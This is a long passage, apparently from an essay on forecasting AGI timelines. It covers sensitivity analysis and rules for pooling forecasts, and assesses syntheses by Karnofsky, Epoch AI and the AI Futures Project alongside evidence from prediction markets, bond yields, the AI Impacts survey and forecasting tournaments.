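Both cases suggest that a forecaster should look for the few inputs that most affect a model's answer. The usual method is a sensitivity analysis, which means changing one input at a time, from its lowest plausible value to its highest, and recording how far the date moves. In Bio Anchors, changing the growth of effective compute moves the date by a decade, while a tenfold change in the requirement moves it by a year or two. In the time-horizon model, the reduction at each doubling matters most. An input that moves the date a lot and has little evidence behind it deserves most of the reader's attention, even if the author discusses it only briefly.

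The next step is to replace those inputs with the reader's own values. In *The practical value of flawed models*, a commentator describes doing this with the *AI 2027* code. They found the superexponential curve suspicious, so they set its probability to about zero. Lifland said in June 2025 that a reader who made the same change but accepted the rest of his updated model would still get more than a 10% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. That figure is far more useful to a sceptic than the headline forecast because it already accounts for their main objection.

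Someone who chooses inputs while watching the output can easily end up with the date they already had in mind. They can avoid some of this by first writing down the values, with a reason for each. Lifland did this when he estimated how much harder some doublings were than others before working out what his answers implied for the curve. Checking whether the chosen values reproduce the past also helps, and is how titotal exposed the bug.

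The forecaster then updates on the rerun. Suppose the 60% report depends mainly on one growth rate, and with the forecaster's own value for it the model gives 35%. If they still put 30% on the model's structure being sound and have a fallback of 15%, they move to

0.3 × 0.35 + 0.7 × 0.15 = 0.21

or 21%, where the headline would have taken them to 28.5%. They might reasonably trust the model more now that its least believable input is gone, and with 50% on its structure they would reach 25%. If their own value for the growth rate had been higher than the author's, the rerun could have come out above 60%, and they should then have moved further than the headline suggested.

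## Rules for pooling several forecasts

A forecaster who gives a report's model a 30% chance of being sound, and would otherwise forecast 15%, is taking a weighted average of the report's probability and 15%. This is the most familiar way to combine forecasts, but other rules can give different answers. Suppose one person gives AGI a 2% chance of arriving by the end of 2030 and another gives it 60%. Averaging their probabilities gives 31%, while averaging their log-odds gives about 15%. Which answer is better depends on why the two people disagree.

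### Four rules

A linear pool is a weighted average of the probabilities. If the weights w₁, w₂ and so on add up to one, then

P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

A log-odds pool averages the log-odds instead:

ln(P/(1 − P)) = w₁ ln(p₁/(1 − p₁)) + w₂ ln(p₂/(1 − p₂)) + …

With equal weights, this is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds, and many forecasters call it that. Probabilities of 2% and 60% correspond to odds of 0.0204 and 1.5. The product of these odds is 0.0306, and its square root is 0.175, which corresponds to a probability of 15%.

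Forecasters can also average dates. They take the number of years until each person's curve reaches, say, 10%, average those numbers, and do the same for every other percentile. Writing Q(q) for the number of years until a curve reaches the probability q, the rule is

Q(q) = w₁Q₁(q) + w₂Q₂(q) + …

The last rule multiplies whole distributions. If f₁(t) is the probability density that the first person gives to date t, then

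f(t) = c × f₁(t) × f₂(t) × …

where the constant c makes the total probability one. The earlier formula for the weight of a report comes from a multiplication like this, of the forecaster's prior by the probability of the report.

To compare all four rules, suppose both people's distributions are normal on the logarithmic scale, with the spread of 0.9 used earlier. The person at 60% then has a median of 3.2 years from the end of 2026, and the person at 2% has a median of 25 years.

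| | Chance of AGI by the end of 2030 | Median | Chance that AGI is over 30 years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 60% | 3.2 years | 1% |
| Second person | 2% | 25 years | 43% |
| Linear pool | 31% | 9 years | 22% |
| Log-odds pool | 15% | 9 years | 6% |
| Average of percentiles | 8% | 14 years | 20% |
| Multiplication | 10% | 9 years | 3% |

Three of the rules give the same median because the two curves are equally wide, but their probabilities differ by a factor of three for 2030 and by a factor of seven for the long wait. A pooled median alone doesn't show how much the choice of rule affected the rest of the forecast. The average of percentiles has a later median because 25 years outweighs 3 in a plain average. Averaging the logarithms of the years would bring the median back to 9 years, with an 18% chance by the end of 2030.

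### What each rule assumes

A linear pool suits a set of rival models when one of them is right. *Average probabilities, not log odds* describes the ideal case, in which one expert has taken all the available information into account, the others have nothing to add, and you have no idea which expert is the right one. Each expert's weight is then the probability that they are the right one, and the formula follows from the ordinary rules of probability. Someone who pools several models without adding a fallback assumes that one of them is right.

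People's final forecasts rarely fit that description. Each person has usually seen part of the evidence and made some allowance for other views, so it would be odd to assume that one of them is right and the rest know nothing. In *My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts*, Jaime Sevilla (2021) recommends the log-odds pool as the default for such forecasts. He recommends the linear pool for models with mutually exclusive assumptions, such as one in which transformative AI comes from today's methods and another in which it comes from emulated brains.

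Averaging percentiles makes most sense when forecasters agree about the shape of the distribution but disagree about where to place it in time. If two narrow distributions are centered on different dates, averaging their percentiles gives a single peak between them, while a linear pool keeps both peaks. The rule fails when a forecaster thinks AGI may never arrive. Someone who gives that a 20% chance has no 90th-percentile date to average.

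Multiplying distributions suits independent measurements of one quantity, like the two private sets of 20 coin flips described earlier. When David Roodman reviewed a draft of Bio Anchors in 2020, he objected that Ajeya Cotra's weighted average of her six anchors throws away information, because all six are supposed to measure the same thing and so ought to agree. He thought that, in principle, she should multiply the distributions instead.

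He also noticed that if two distributions barely overlap, their product can put most of its probability in the gap between them. Suppose the two people in the table had been more confident, each with a spread of 0.4 instead of 0.9. Each would give about a 3% chance to AGI arriving between 6.8 and 11.9 years from now, but the product would give it 68%. That is reasonable if both people are making small, independent errors about the same date, but not if one of them has misunderstood AI progress, because the product then confidently predicts a period that both consider unlikely.

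Other readers replied that Cotra's anchors were rival hypotheses. The short-horizon and long-horizon anchors, for example, can't both describe the first transformative system, so multiplying them has no clear meaning. The replies seem right about those two anchors. But Roodman said he cared less about the mechanical rule than about finding the most plausible way to reconcile the frameworks, which is useful advice for anyone averaging models that contradict one another.

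### Evidence before or after pooling

A group that uses the log-odds pool gets the same result whether it pools its forecasts before or after updating on new evidence. Statisticians call this property external Bayesianity. It holds for any fixed weights that add up to one, provided everyone agrees on the strength of the evidence. Suppose the people at 2% and 60% see a test result that both consider three times as likely if AGI will arrive by the end of 2030 as if it won't. If they update separately, they move to about 6% and 82%, and the pool of those figures is 34%. If they pool first, they start from 15%, and the same evidence takes them to 34%.

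A linear pool with fixed weights doesn't have this property. Pooling first gives 31%, which the evidence raises to 57%, but pooling afterwards gives only 44%. The 44% is too low if the two forecasts come from rival models, because the result was more to be expected under the 60% model than under the other. Bayes' rule would raise that model's weight from 50% to 68%, and then

0.68 × 0.82 + 0.32 × 0.06 = 0.57

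so the two orders agree again. Anyone who maintains a linear pool of models therefore has to update the weights as well as the forecasts.

Multiplying forecasts goes wrong because it counts the same evidence once for each person who has used it. Starting from even odds, the product of the two forecasts is 3%, and the test result should raise it to 8%. If both people update on the result before multiplying, the product is 22%. The average of percentiles also depends on whether the group pools before or after updating. If 2030 ends without AGI, the pooled median in the table moves to 15.6 years when the group pools first and to 16.4 years when it updates first.

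For AGI forecasts, the more common problem is that some forecasters have updated and others haven't. A published forecast may be a year old, and no pooling rule can determine from the number alone which AI models the forecaster had seen.

### Averaging log-odds or averaging probabilities

Sevilla prefers log-odds pooling partly because it is externally Bayesian and partly because he thinks it handles extreme forecasts well. A forecast of one chance in 100,000 should reflect very strong evidence. If the person at 2% had given that forecast instead, the linear pool would have fallen only from 31% to 30%, while the log-odds pool would have fallen from 15% to 0.4%.

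*Average probabilities, not log odds* treats that sensitivity as a fault, because one unreliable source can move the result arbitrarily far. The essay also argues that probabilities are the right scale for making decisions. If an event is important enough that small probabilities matter, the chance that the less extreme expert is right should matter more than how extreme the other expert is.

The comments under the essay include one example that favors pooling log-odds and one that favors averaging probabilities. In the first, nine people estimate a lottery ticket's chance of winning at 1 in 100 million, and a tenth says 1 in 10. The average probability is about 1 in 100, which would make lottery tickets a bargain, while the log-odds pool is about 1 in 20 million. In the second, the question is whether you will catch a virus containing a particular genetic sequence. Nine people may work out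 that any given sequence is very rare, while the tenth looks it up and finds it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19. The ten estimates could be the same as for the lottery, but here the tenth person's deserves the most weight.

The essay's main objection to pooling log-odds is that the resulting probabilities may not sum to 100%. Suppose three people divide the future into three periods, and each gives a different period a 50% chance of being when AGI arrives and the other two 25% each. By symmetry, the pooled probability should be a third for every period, which is what the linear pool gives. The log-odds pool gives each period 32.5%, for a total of about 97%. Pooling the cumulative curves instead brings the total to 100%, but gives the three periods 32.5%, 35% and 32.5%, even though the forecasts together don't favor the middle period.

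One reply is to rescale the answers so that they add up. The essay's author objects that a probability would then depend on which other questions people had been asked. For instance, in the first example, if a group asks only whether AGI will arrive by the end of 2030, the log-odds pool of 2% and 60% is 15%. If the group instead pools the densities for every date by the same method and rescales them, the probability is 18%.

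Log-odds pooling has performed modestly better than probability averaging on real forecasts. Sevilla knew of two large tests, one using Metaculus questions, and in both the log-odds pool beat the average probability and the median. A later version of the Metaculus test covered 899 yes-or-no questions with known answers and used a log score, which penalises confident mistakes and is better when lower. With more weight on recent forecasts, log-odds pooling scored 0.370 and probability averaging scored 0.392. With equal weights, they scored 0.410 and 0.439 respectively. Changing the weights therefore helped more than changing the rule, as Sevilla had also concluded from the earlier data.

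These results may not carry over to AGI timelines. The Metaculus questions all settled within a few years, and the test scored each one separately, so it didn't penalize a rule whose probabilities for related questions failed to add up. The results are still a good reason to prefer log-odds when pooling people's forecasts on a single question about a single date. The objection about adding up is stronger for a whole distribution, where it makes sense to calculate both pools and see whether the difference matters.

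A simulation in the comments on the essay gives a plausible explanation for the result. In it, a probability changes as news arrives, and each expert reports its value at a random moment, without knowing whose report is the most recent. Probabilities tend to become more extreme as an event approaches, so the more extreme forecasts usually come from better-informed experts. Averaging log-odds gives those forecasts more influence, and across a wide range of settings in the simulation it did better than averaging probabilities. AGI forecasters are in a somewhat similar position, since they follow the same news and wrote down their numbers at different times.

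### Extremizing

A pooled forecast can be too cautious even when every member of the group is well calibrated. Each person holds back because of what they don't know, but the group as a whole knows more than any of its members. Extremizing corrects for this by moving the pooled forecast further from a starting point. If L is the pooled log-odds and L₀ is the log-odds at the starting point, the extremized value is

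L₀ + d(L − L₀)

where d is greater than one.

Satopää and colleagues developed a model that shows when this should help. In the model, all the relevant information is a large pool of small pieces, some positive and some negative, and the event happens if their total is positive. Each forecaster sees the sum of only some of the pieces. Suppose two forecasters each see 30% of the information and both give the event a 25% chance. The best combined forecast is 25% if they see the same pieces, 22% if they share four fifths of what they see, 17% if they share half, and 4% if they share nothing.

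The difference between 25% and 4% comes entirely from the overlap. Extremizing the forecasts of people who have read the same reports would count those reports twice. Satopää and colleagues suggest averaging the forecasts of people who work closely together, and using methods that produce a more extreme pooled forecast for people who deliberately study separate sources. Most published AGI forecasts are closer to the first case, since many rely on METR's time horizons.

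The model also implies that if forecasters have different amounts of information, extremizing their average slightly is more likely to improve it than to make it worse. This result assumes that every forecaster is calibrated, which nobody has been able to check for AGI.

In the model, the event has a 50% chance before anyone looks at the evidence. AGI by 2030 has no such obvious starting point, and the choice of one can reverse the direction of the correction. With d at 1.5 and a starting point of 50%, extremizing lowers the pooled 15% from the first example to 7%. If everyone started at 5% and their evidence moved the pooled forecast up to 15%, extremizing raises it to 24%. A forecaster who can't decide between those starting points has no basis for extremizing in either direction.

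The Metaculus data show the same dependence on a smaller scale. In the test with 899 questions, setting d to about 1.55, the best value in hindsight, improved the log-odds pool's score from 0.370 to 0.350. Extremizing away from the site's historical rate of "yes" answers, 36%, worked better than extremizing away from 50%. But in the earlier version of the test, a factor of 2.5 made the score worse, and part of the benefit came from years when Metaculus members were underconfident. Sevilla therefore recommends extremizing for communities whose past pooled forecasts have been underconfident, and no community has such a record on AGI.

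### Karnofsky's synthesis of 2021

Many influential forecasts combine several sources without any formula. In 2021 Karnofsky, in *AI Timelines*, drew on a survey of AI researchers and a set of technical reports, many of them produced by Open Philanthropy. Three of the sources gave probabilities that he could compare directly:

| Source | By 2036 | By about 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers | About 20% | About 50% | About 70% |
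| Bio Anchors | More than 10% | About 50% (by 2055) | About 80% |
| Semi-informative priors | 8% | 13% | 20% |
| Karnofsky's overall forecast | More than 10% | About 50% | About two thirds |

The semi-informative priors come from a report by Tom Davidson, who deliberately ignores almost everything about how AI works. He treats the history of AI research as a series of failed attempts to build AGI, and estimates how likely the next attempts are to succeed from the number of past attempts and how fast investment is growing.

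Karnofsky didn't publish any weights, but his overall probabilities give some idea of them. If he had used a linear pool with equal weights on the survey and Bio Anchors, his two-thirds probability by 2100 would imply a weight of about 15% on Davidson's report, while his 50% by 2060 would imply almost none. No fixed set of weights fits both probabilities well.

Karnofsky probably used Davidson's report to check whether his prior was reasonable, and the survey and Bio Anchors to set the dates, rather than averaging in Davidson's figures. He lists the report under "burden of proof", along with work on economic growth and past AI hype, and takes from it that the field is young and investment is growing quickly, so transformative AI this century wouldn't be very surprising. A good forecaster may well reason this way, but readers can't easily change one step and see how the forecast changes. If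 someone doubted Bio Anchors, they would have to guess how far to move Karnofsky's 50%.

### Epoch AI's review of 2023

Two years later, Epoch AI published a more explicit synthesis of five models and five forecasts based on judgement. Eight staff members weighted each model by how likely they thought its method and assumptions were to be essentially accurate, and each judgement-based forecast by how likely they thought the forecaster was to be well calibrated. Epoch then scaled each person's weights to add up to one and averaged them across the staff.

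Besides Bio Anchors and Davidson's report, the models included one that extrapolates the rate of important discoveries, one that estimates when people could emulate a whole brain on a computer, and one based on past shifts to faster economic growth. The judgement-based forecasts came from Metaculus members, the 2022 AI Impacts survey, Cotra, Karnofsky, and Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with strong track records.

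| Forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bio Anchors | 8% | 47% | 78% | 2052 | 0.50 |
| Semi-informative priors | 6% | 11% | 20% | After 2100 | 0.28 |
| Shifts in economic growth | 3% | 8% | 21% | After 2100 | 0.16 |
| Rate of discoveries | 4% | 8% | 15% | After 3000 | 0.03 |
| Whole brain emulation | 1% | 25% | 88% | 2064 | 0.03 |
| Published pool of the models (linear) | 8% | 27% | 54% | 2089 | |
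| Samotsvety | 28% | 60% | 89% | 2043 | 0.40 |
| Metaculus | 29% | 63% | 83% | 2039 | 0.23 |
| Cotra | 15% | 60% | 97% | 2040 | 0.17 |
| Karnofsky | 24% | 44% | 67% | 2060 | 0.12 |
| AI Impacts survey | 12% | 40% | 74% | 2059 | 0.08 |
| Published pool of the judgements (log-odds) | 25% | 57% | 88% | 2045 | |

Epoch AI used a linear pool for the models, because each starts from different assumptions, and a log-odds pool for the judgements, because those were people's final views. This is the same division that Sevilla recommends. But the two medians, 2089 and 2045, differ by 44 years, and a reader could easily take this for the effect of the rule. Applying both rules to both sets of figures in the table shows otherwise:

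| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models, linear pool | 6% | 29% | 51% |
| Models, log-odds pool | 6% | 24% | 51% |
| Judgements, linear pool | 24% | 57% | 85% |
| Judgements, log-odds pool | 24% | 57% | 88% |

The choice of pooling rule changes the figures by at most five percentage points. Under either rule, the median is close to 2100 for the model-based forecasts and before 2050 for the judgement-based ones, so nearly all of the 44-year gap between the medians comes from the forecasts being pooled. The judgement-based forecasters either put little weight on the slower models or knew things the models left out. Epoch AI thought most of them were extrapolating recent progress in machine learning.

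The recalculated figures differ slightly from the published pools because Epoch AI fitted a smooth curve to each forecast and pooled the curves. For example, the published linear pool gives 8% by 2030, which equals the highest figure among the five models, and no average of the listed figures with those weights could be that high. The fitting also changed some of the inputs. Karnofsky had given more than a 10% chance by 2036. Epoch AI drew his curve through his figures for 2060 and 2100 without using the one for 2036, and the curve gives 10% by 2024 and 24% by 2030. Epoch AI warned that this extrapolation would miss important parts of his view.

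The weights affected the pooled forecast much more than the pooling rule did. One staff member put 83% on Bio Anchors, and in a linear pool their weights give a 41% chance of AGI by 2050 and a median in the 2060s. Another put 14% on it, and their weights give a 16% chance by 2050 and only 33% by 2100. Averaging the staff's weights produced a median of 2089, which few of them may have found especially likely. That median is also sensitive to small changes, because the pooled curve rises by only about half a percentage point a year around then. Adding five points to the curve would bring the median forward by about nine years.

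Epoch AI nevertheless warned that the models' pool was even more sensitive to the choice of rule than to the weights. This is hard to see at the three dates in the table but clearer at later dates. Under some models, AGI has a large chance of taking centuries, and the linear pool reaches 90% only in 3022. Averaging the models' medians using the staff's weights would give a date after 2101, possibly much later, because the review reports three of those medians only as "after" some year.

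A reader in 2023 who wanted one number had better reason to use the judgement-based date of 2045 than the model-based date of 2089, because the judgement-based forecasters could consider the models as well as evidence the models left out. Averaging the two dates would have been a poor compromise, because it would have counted Bio Anchors several times. Cotra's personal forecast was an update of that model, and Karnofsky had relied on it too. The ten forecasts were also for different milestones, and the emulation model didn't forecast AGI directly.

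### Three methods in one forecast

By August 2026, the AI Futures Project was pooling three methods of estimating when an automated coder would arrive. Its original model relied on METR's time horizons. The group added one method based on the leading AI company's revenue and another based on coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers at AI companies work with AI than without it.

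In the uplift method, the group assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were that uplift was 2, that uplift minus one was doubling every 5 months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. That gives a date in the first half of 2028. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, which the group derived from surveys of Anthropic's employees, the date would be late 2027.

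Each author chose their own weights for the three methods, and the model combined the results in a weighted mixture (a linear pool). They gave uplift the most weight because they found it clearer what level of uplift an automated coder would require than what revenue or time horizon, and because they thought uplift followed a steadier exponential trend than time horizons did. Time horizons are easier to measure than uplift, and they reflect coding ability more directly than revenue does.

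A linear pool is safer than multiplying the distributions if one of the trends turns out to predict poorly. All three methods estimate the date of the same event, which is a reason to multiply. But multiplying treats their errors as independent, which they hardly are, because the methods share the same model and many of the same assumptions about growth in computing power. The methods gave similar dates here, so the weights had little effect on the pooled median.

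If three methods produce identical distributions, their linear pool is the same distribution, so it doesn't reflect any extra confidence that their agreement might justify. Kokotajlo thought the agreement was a reason for somewhat more confidence, and adjusted his final forecast by hand. He says he guessed the parameters without first working out the results. However, the group admits that it may have subconsciously chosen parameters to fit its existing views, and Eli Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift model before he set his own parameters for it.

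Lifland made his final forecast later than his model's to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. He had made a similar adjustment to the *AI 2027* model, moving its date for a superhuman coder from December 2028 to 2030, and by August 2026 he thought the later date looked more accurate. Kokotajlo and Lifland started from the same three methods, but Kokotajlo became more confident than his pool while Lifland moved later than his. Both decisions depended on how much they trusted a model they had built together.

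## Markets, surveys and forecasting panels: what weight their records support

Kokotajlo and Lifland had little evidence about how far to trust a model they had only just extended. Markets, surveys and forecasting panels have longer records, which include many AI questions whose outcomes we now know, and a forecaster can use those records to decide how much weight each source deserves. But almost all of these questions concern things like test scores and revenue a few years ahead, and it's unclear how well a source's accuracy on them predicts its accuracy about a date that could be decades away.

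### Markets and platforms

Market prices are hard to beat on everyday questions about current events. ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test of how well AI systems forecast, takes some of its questions from prediction markets and platforms. *The copier line*, an analysis of those questions, compares each entry with the price the entrant could see. Of 527 entries, 437 did significantly worse than the price, so most would have done better by copying it. If every entry had been as good as the price, only about 13 would have done significantly worse by chance.

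Some traders beat the market. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that FutureSearch gained 6% in a few months on a $100,000 portfolio on Kalshi, a real-money market, by betting where its AI's forecast differed from the price. A developer at another forecasting company, Preseen, turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. That was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, so it is weak evidence of what a typical trader can do.

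One problem with a contract on AGI by the end of 2035, compared with one on next month's inflation, is the long wait for the money. Suppose a trader gives AGI a 40% chance by then and could earn 4% a year elsewhere. A contract that pays a dollar in nine years if AGI arrives is worth 28 cents to them today, and the opposite contract, with its 60% chance of paying, is worth 42 cents. So the trader will bet on AGI only if the price is 28 cents or less, and against it only if the price is 58 cents or more. Between those prices, they won't trade, so they won't move the price towards their own forecast.

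The distortion from forgone interest is worse for unlikely events. A trader who gives AGI a 5% chance has no reason to bet against it until the price reaches 33 cents. Traders can sell before 2035, but then they are betting on what other traders will think. An exchange that pays interest on the money it holds removes much of the problem.

The long wait for a payoff deters most people from trading contracts on distant AGI dates, so one enthusiast with a few thousand dollars may be able to move the price. A professional who noticed would earn too little from correcting it to bother. Astral Codex Ten makes the general point that gamblers don't want to wait fifty years to be paid, and also complains that prediction markets and Metaculus play games with their resolution criteria, the rules that decide which side has won.

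For AGI, those rules matter a lot. Suppose AGI has a 5% chance of arriving by the deadline. If it arrives, the judges have an 80% chance of recognizing it, and if it doesn't, they have a 10% chance of declaring it anyway. The chance of a payout is then

0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.135

which is nearly three times the chance of AGI. A contract that pays when some company announces AGI would be easier to settle, but its price would mostly be a forecast of what the company will say.

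Winnings from a bet on AGI may also be worth less to a trader if AGI arrives, because everyone is rich, money has stopped mattering, or the trader is dead. If a dollar would be worth half as much to them then, a trader who gives AGI a 40% chance will treat 25 cents as the fair price for a contract that pays $1 if AGI arrives, since (0.40 × 0.5) / (0.40 × 0.5 + 0.60) = 0.25. This pushes AGI prices down, while the other problems can push them either way.

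Metaculus forecasters stake no money, so they avoid the problems of tied-up capital and worthless winnings. But they lose little by leaving an old forecast in place, and the resolution criteria are as hard for Metaculus to write as for anyone else. 80,000 Hours says Metaculus members have a good collective record on near-term political and economic events, but suspects that those who answer the AGI question are unusually interested in AI. The Metaculus median is therefore best treated as the view of an interested group with good general judgement, and a long-dated market price as a wide range around the quoted price.

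### What interest rates imply

In *AGI and the EMH*, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish (2023) looked for a forecast of AGI in a far bigger market, government bonds. (The EMH is the efficient market hypothesis, that prices already reflect what traders know.) People who expect AI to make them much richer have less reason to save now, and people who expect it to kill them have even less. Both groups would save less and borrow more, which would raise real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. Long-term real rates in the United States were below 2% at the time, so the three economists concluded that investors did not expect transformative AI in the next thirty years.

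A standard formula for the real rate shows the size of the effect:

r = ρ + θg + δ

Here ρ is people's impatience, g is the growth rate of consumption, θ is how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer, and δ is the yearly chance of extinction. If ρ is 1%, θ is 1 and there is no extinction risk, growth of 2% a year gives a real interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%.

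Investors who think AGI is merely possible would move rates much less. If a bond makes a single payment in thirty years, the worst case is that AGI arrives first and makes that payment worthless to its owner. A probability p of AGI by then can therefore lower the bond's price by at most a fraction p. This raises the bond's yearly return by at most −ln(1 − p)/30, which is about 0.4 percentage points for a 10% chance of AGI, 0.7 for 20%, 2.3 for 50% and 5.4 for 80%. Low rates are therefore decent evidence that investors as a group don't consider AGI nearly certain. But they don't show whether investors put the chance at 10% or 20%, because changes in government borrowing or inflation risk could easily hide a difference of 0.4 points.

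One objection to the argument is that bond investors may not have thought about AGI. The paper's answer is that anyone who expects AGI soon can bet on higher rates and collect the profit once other investors catch on, while money is still useful. This works only if the others catch on well before AGI arrives. People who expect AI to lower their wages might also save more, so that they own some capital when it happens, which would push rates down.

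Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi tested the link between interest rates and AGI expectations in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), using bond yields around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields fell on average and stayed lower for weeks. If the releases led investors to expect AGI sooner, yields should have risen under the theory. Either investors took something else from the releases, such as a smaller chance of extreme outcomes, or rates are a poor guide to what they believe about AGI.

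The forecaster with a median of 12 years gives AGI an 85% chance of arriving within thirty years. If they think today's rates are 1.5 times as likely if AGI takes longer than thirty years as if it arrives sooner, they should lower that chance to 79%. It's hard to see how the argument could justify a much bigger change.

### The AI Impacts survey

AI Impacts chooses its respondents from lists of published researchers, so it avoids the self-selection of a website. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that for the newest edition, the team emailed 19,874 addresses in December 2024, belonging to people who had published in 2023 at one of six leading venues (the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the journal JMLR). The team received 2,052 responses (10%) and analyzed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

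The 2023 edition had a response rate of 15%. AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the survey's method by comparing it with a survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, which was 53% larger but had a response rate of 4% and didn't appear to report any effort to reduce non-response bias. The comparison is fair, but it doesn't show whether the people who ignored the invitation think like those who answered. If respondents gave AGI by some date a 30% chance on average, and the other 85% of invitees would have said 20%, the average across all invitees would be 21.5%.

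Portfolio reports that the survey team thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because their employers now publish less at these venues. Adding them would barely move the median. If another 158 people, a tenth of the sample, had answered and all had given dates before 2042, the new median would be the date now at about the 45th percentile. The survey's main loss is these researchers' knowledge of unreleased systems, which would be diluted by the 1,580 other answers even if they were included. A forecaster does better to treat company researchers as a separate source and allow for their incentives.

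AI Impacts widened its survey from two venues to six between 2022 and 2023, so some of the difference between the two years' results could come from asking different people.

Respondents have often expected AI to manage individual tasks later than it did. In 2022 they expected it to write simple Python code by around 2027. In 2023 they changed this to 2025, although according to 80,000 Hours, AI could arguably do it already and certainly could by 2024. In the newest edition, the median date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054 (Benjamin Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had solved one of them, though mathematicians may need years to validate the result.

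The surveyed AI researchers' answers also contradict each other in ways that go beyond the gap between their forecasts for tasks and for occupations. In 2023 they gave machines a 25% chance of beating people at every task by the early 2030s, but only a 5% chance of being able to do an AI researcher's job by 2033. As 80,000 Hours says, doing AI research and forecasting it are different skills, and a specialist in one kind of algorithm may not have thought much about the field as a whole.

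Scoring forecasts only by milestones that have already happened makes the forecasts look too late. A milestone that respondents expect in 2040 can enter the record in 2026 only by arriving early, while those that will arrive late are still missing. Even with perfectly calibrated forecasts, half of all milestones should arrive before their median date. Respondents to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gave at least even odds that by 2028 AI could build a payment-processing site from scratch or write a song that passes for a popular musician's. If AI does one of these in 2026, that alone isn't evidence of bias. A fair score needs either every milestone whose median date has passed, including those that haven't happened, or questions about a fixed date.

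### The persuasion tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 used fixed dates for many of its questions. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons and biology, who answered 172 questions. By the time of the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the outcomes of 38 were known. On AI, participants had given these probabilities to what in fact happened:

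| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, an exam in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts did better on the AI questions, but over all 38 questions the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both beat a sample of educated members of the public by a wide margin. But the typical participant did not beat a simple rule that extends the current trend, or even one that assumes nothing will change. The median of everyone's answers was much more accurate, but it still didn't beat the trend rule.

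The errors went the other way on green technology, where both groups expected too much progress. Experts had expected clean hydrogen to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts also overestimated carbon capture by more than superforecasters did. The experts expected more change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology but were closer to the truth only about AI, so their better AI score may come from a general expectation of fast change.

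Superforecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened and adjust a little for the case at hand. Astral Codex Ten suggests that AI may be a field where this does worse than reasoning from a big idea, such as scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the computation used to train it. But the article also notes that AI abilities rise together, so someone who underestimated one will have underestimated most of them, and the underestimates from 2022 to 2026 could count as a single mistake that won't necessarily recur.

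### LEAP and Todd's scores

The institute's standing panel, LEAP, has been forecasting since the summer of 2025, and its early results resemble the tournament's. Late that year, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, by solving five problems out of 15. A model that can solve 14% of such problems would get five or more right about one time in 20, and because the question counts the best score of any model, several models had a chance to score that high by luck. The result therefore probably exaggerates the experts' error, though their forecast was still too low.

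In spring 2026 the panel forecast the length of the software tasks that AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year, as measured by METR. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public, from a starting point of 1.5 hours. The experts' median implies a doubling about every seven months. If the length instead doubled every four months, as several groups had recently estimated, it would reach about 6.4 hours by December.

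Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours and sits on the LEAP panel, collected many such results in October 2026 and concluded that almost everyone had underestimated AI over the previous 18 months. By his account superforecasters and the public did worst, AI experts did somewhat better, and only the leaders of AI companies were too optimistic. He scores his own forecasts too. Of five he made formally for LEAP, three fell within his stated range and the other two were much too slow. He chose which forecasts to discuss and graded himself, so his figures are worth checking against the institute's where possible:

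| Question | Forecast | Outcome according to Todd | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of software task at 80% success, end of 2026 | "Most" said 3 hours, Todd 6 | 3 hours reached in April | METR posted 3 hours 6 minutes on May 8, above the public's median but below the experts' and superforecasters' |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | Todd 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 | The institute gives 33% |
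| FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, end of 2026 | Todd 32% | 94% by September 2026 | None found |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July | None found |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | "Most" said 4% | 5.7% | None found |

The two LiveCodeBench figures may come from different sets of problems, but both are well above the forecasts. On METR's measure, Todd overstates how badly the panel did. By May only one of the three median forecasts had been passed, although the other two were very likely to be passed in the more than seven months left.

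Forecasters haven't underestimated AI on every measure. Todd notes that most of them, himself included, correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the combined forecast for 2025 from an earlier survey was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put measurable progress that year at about 65% of the pace in its AI 2027 scenario.

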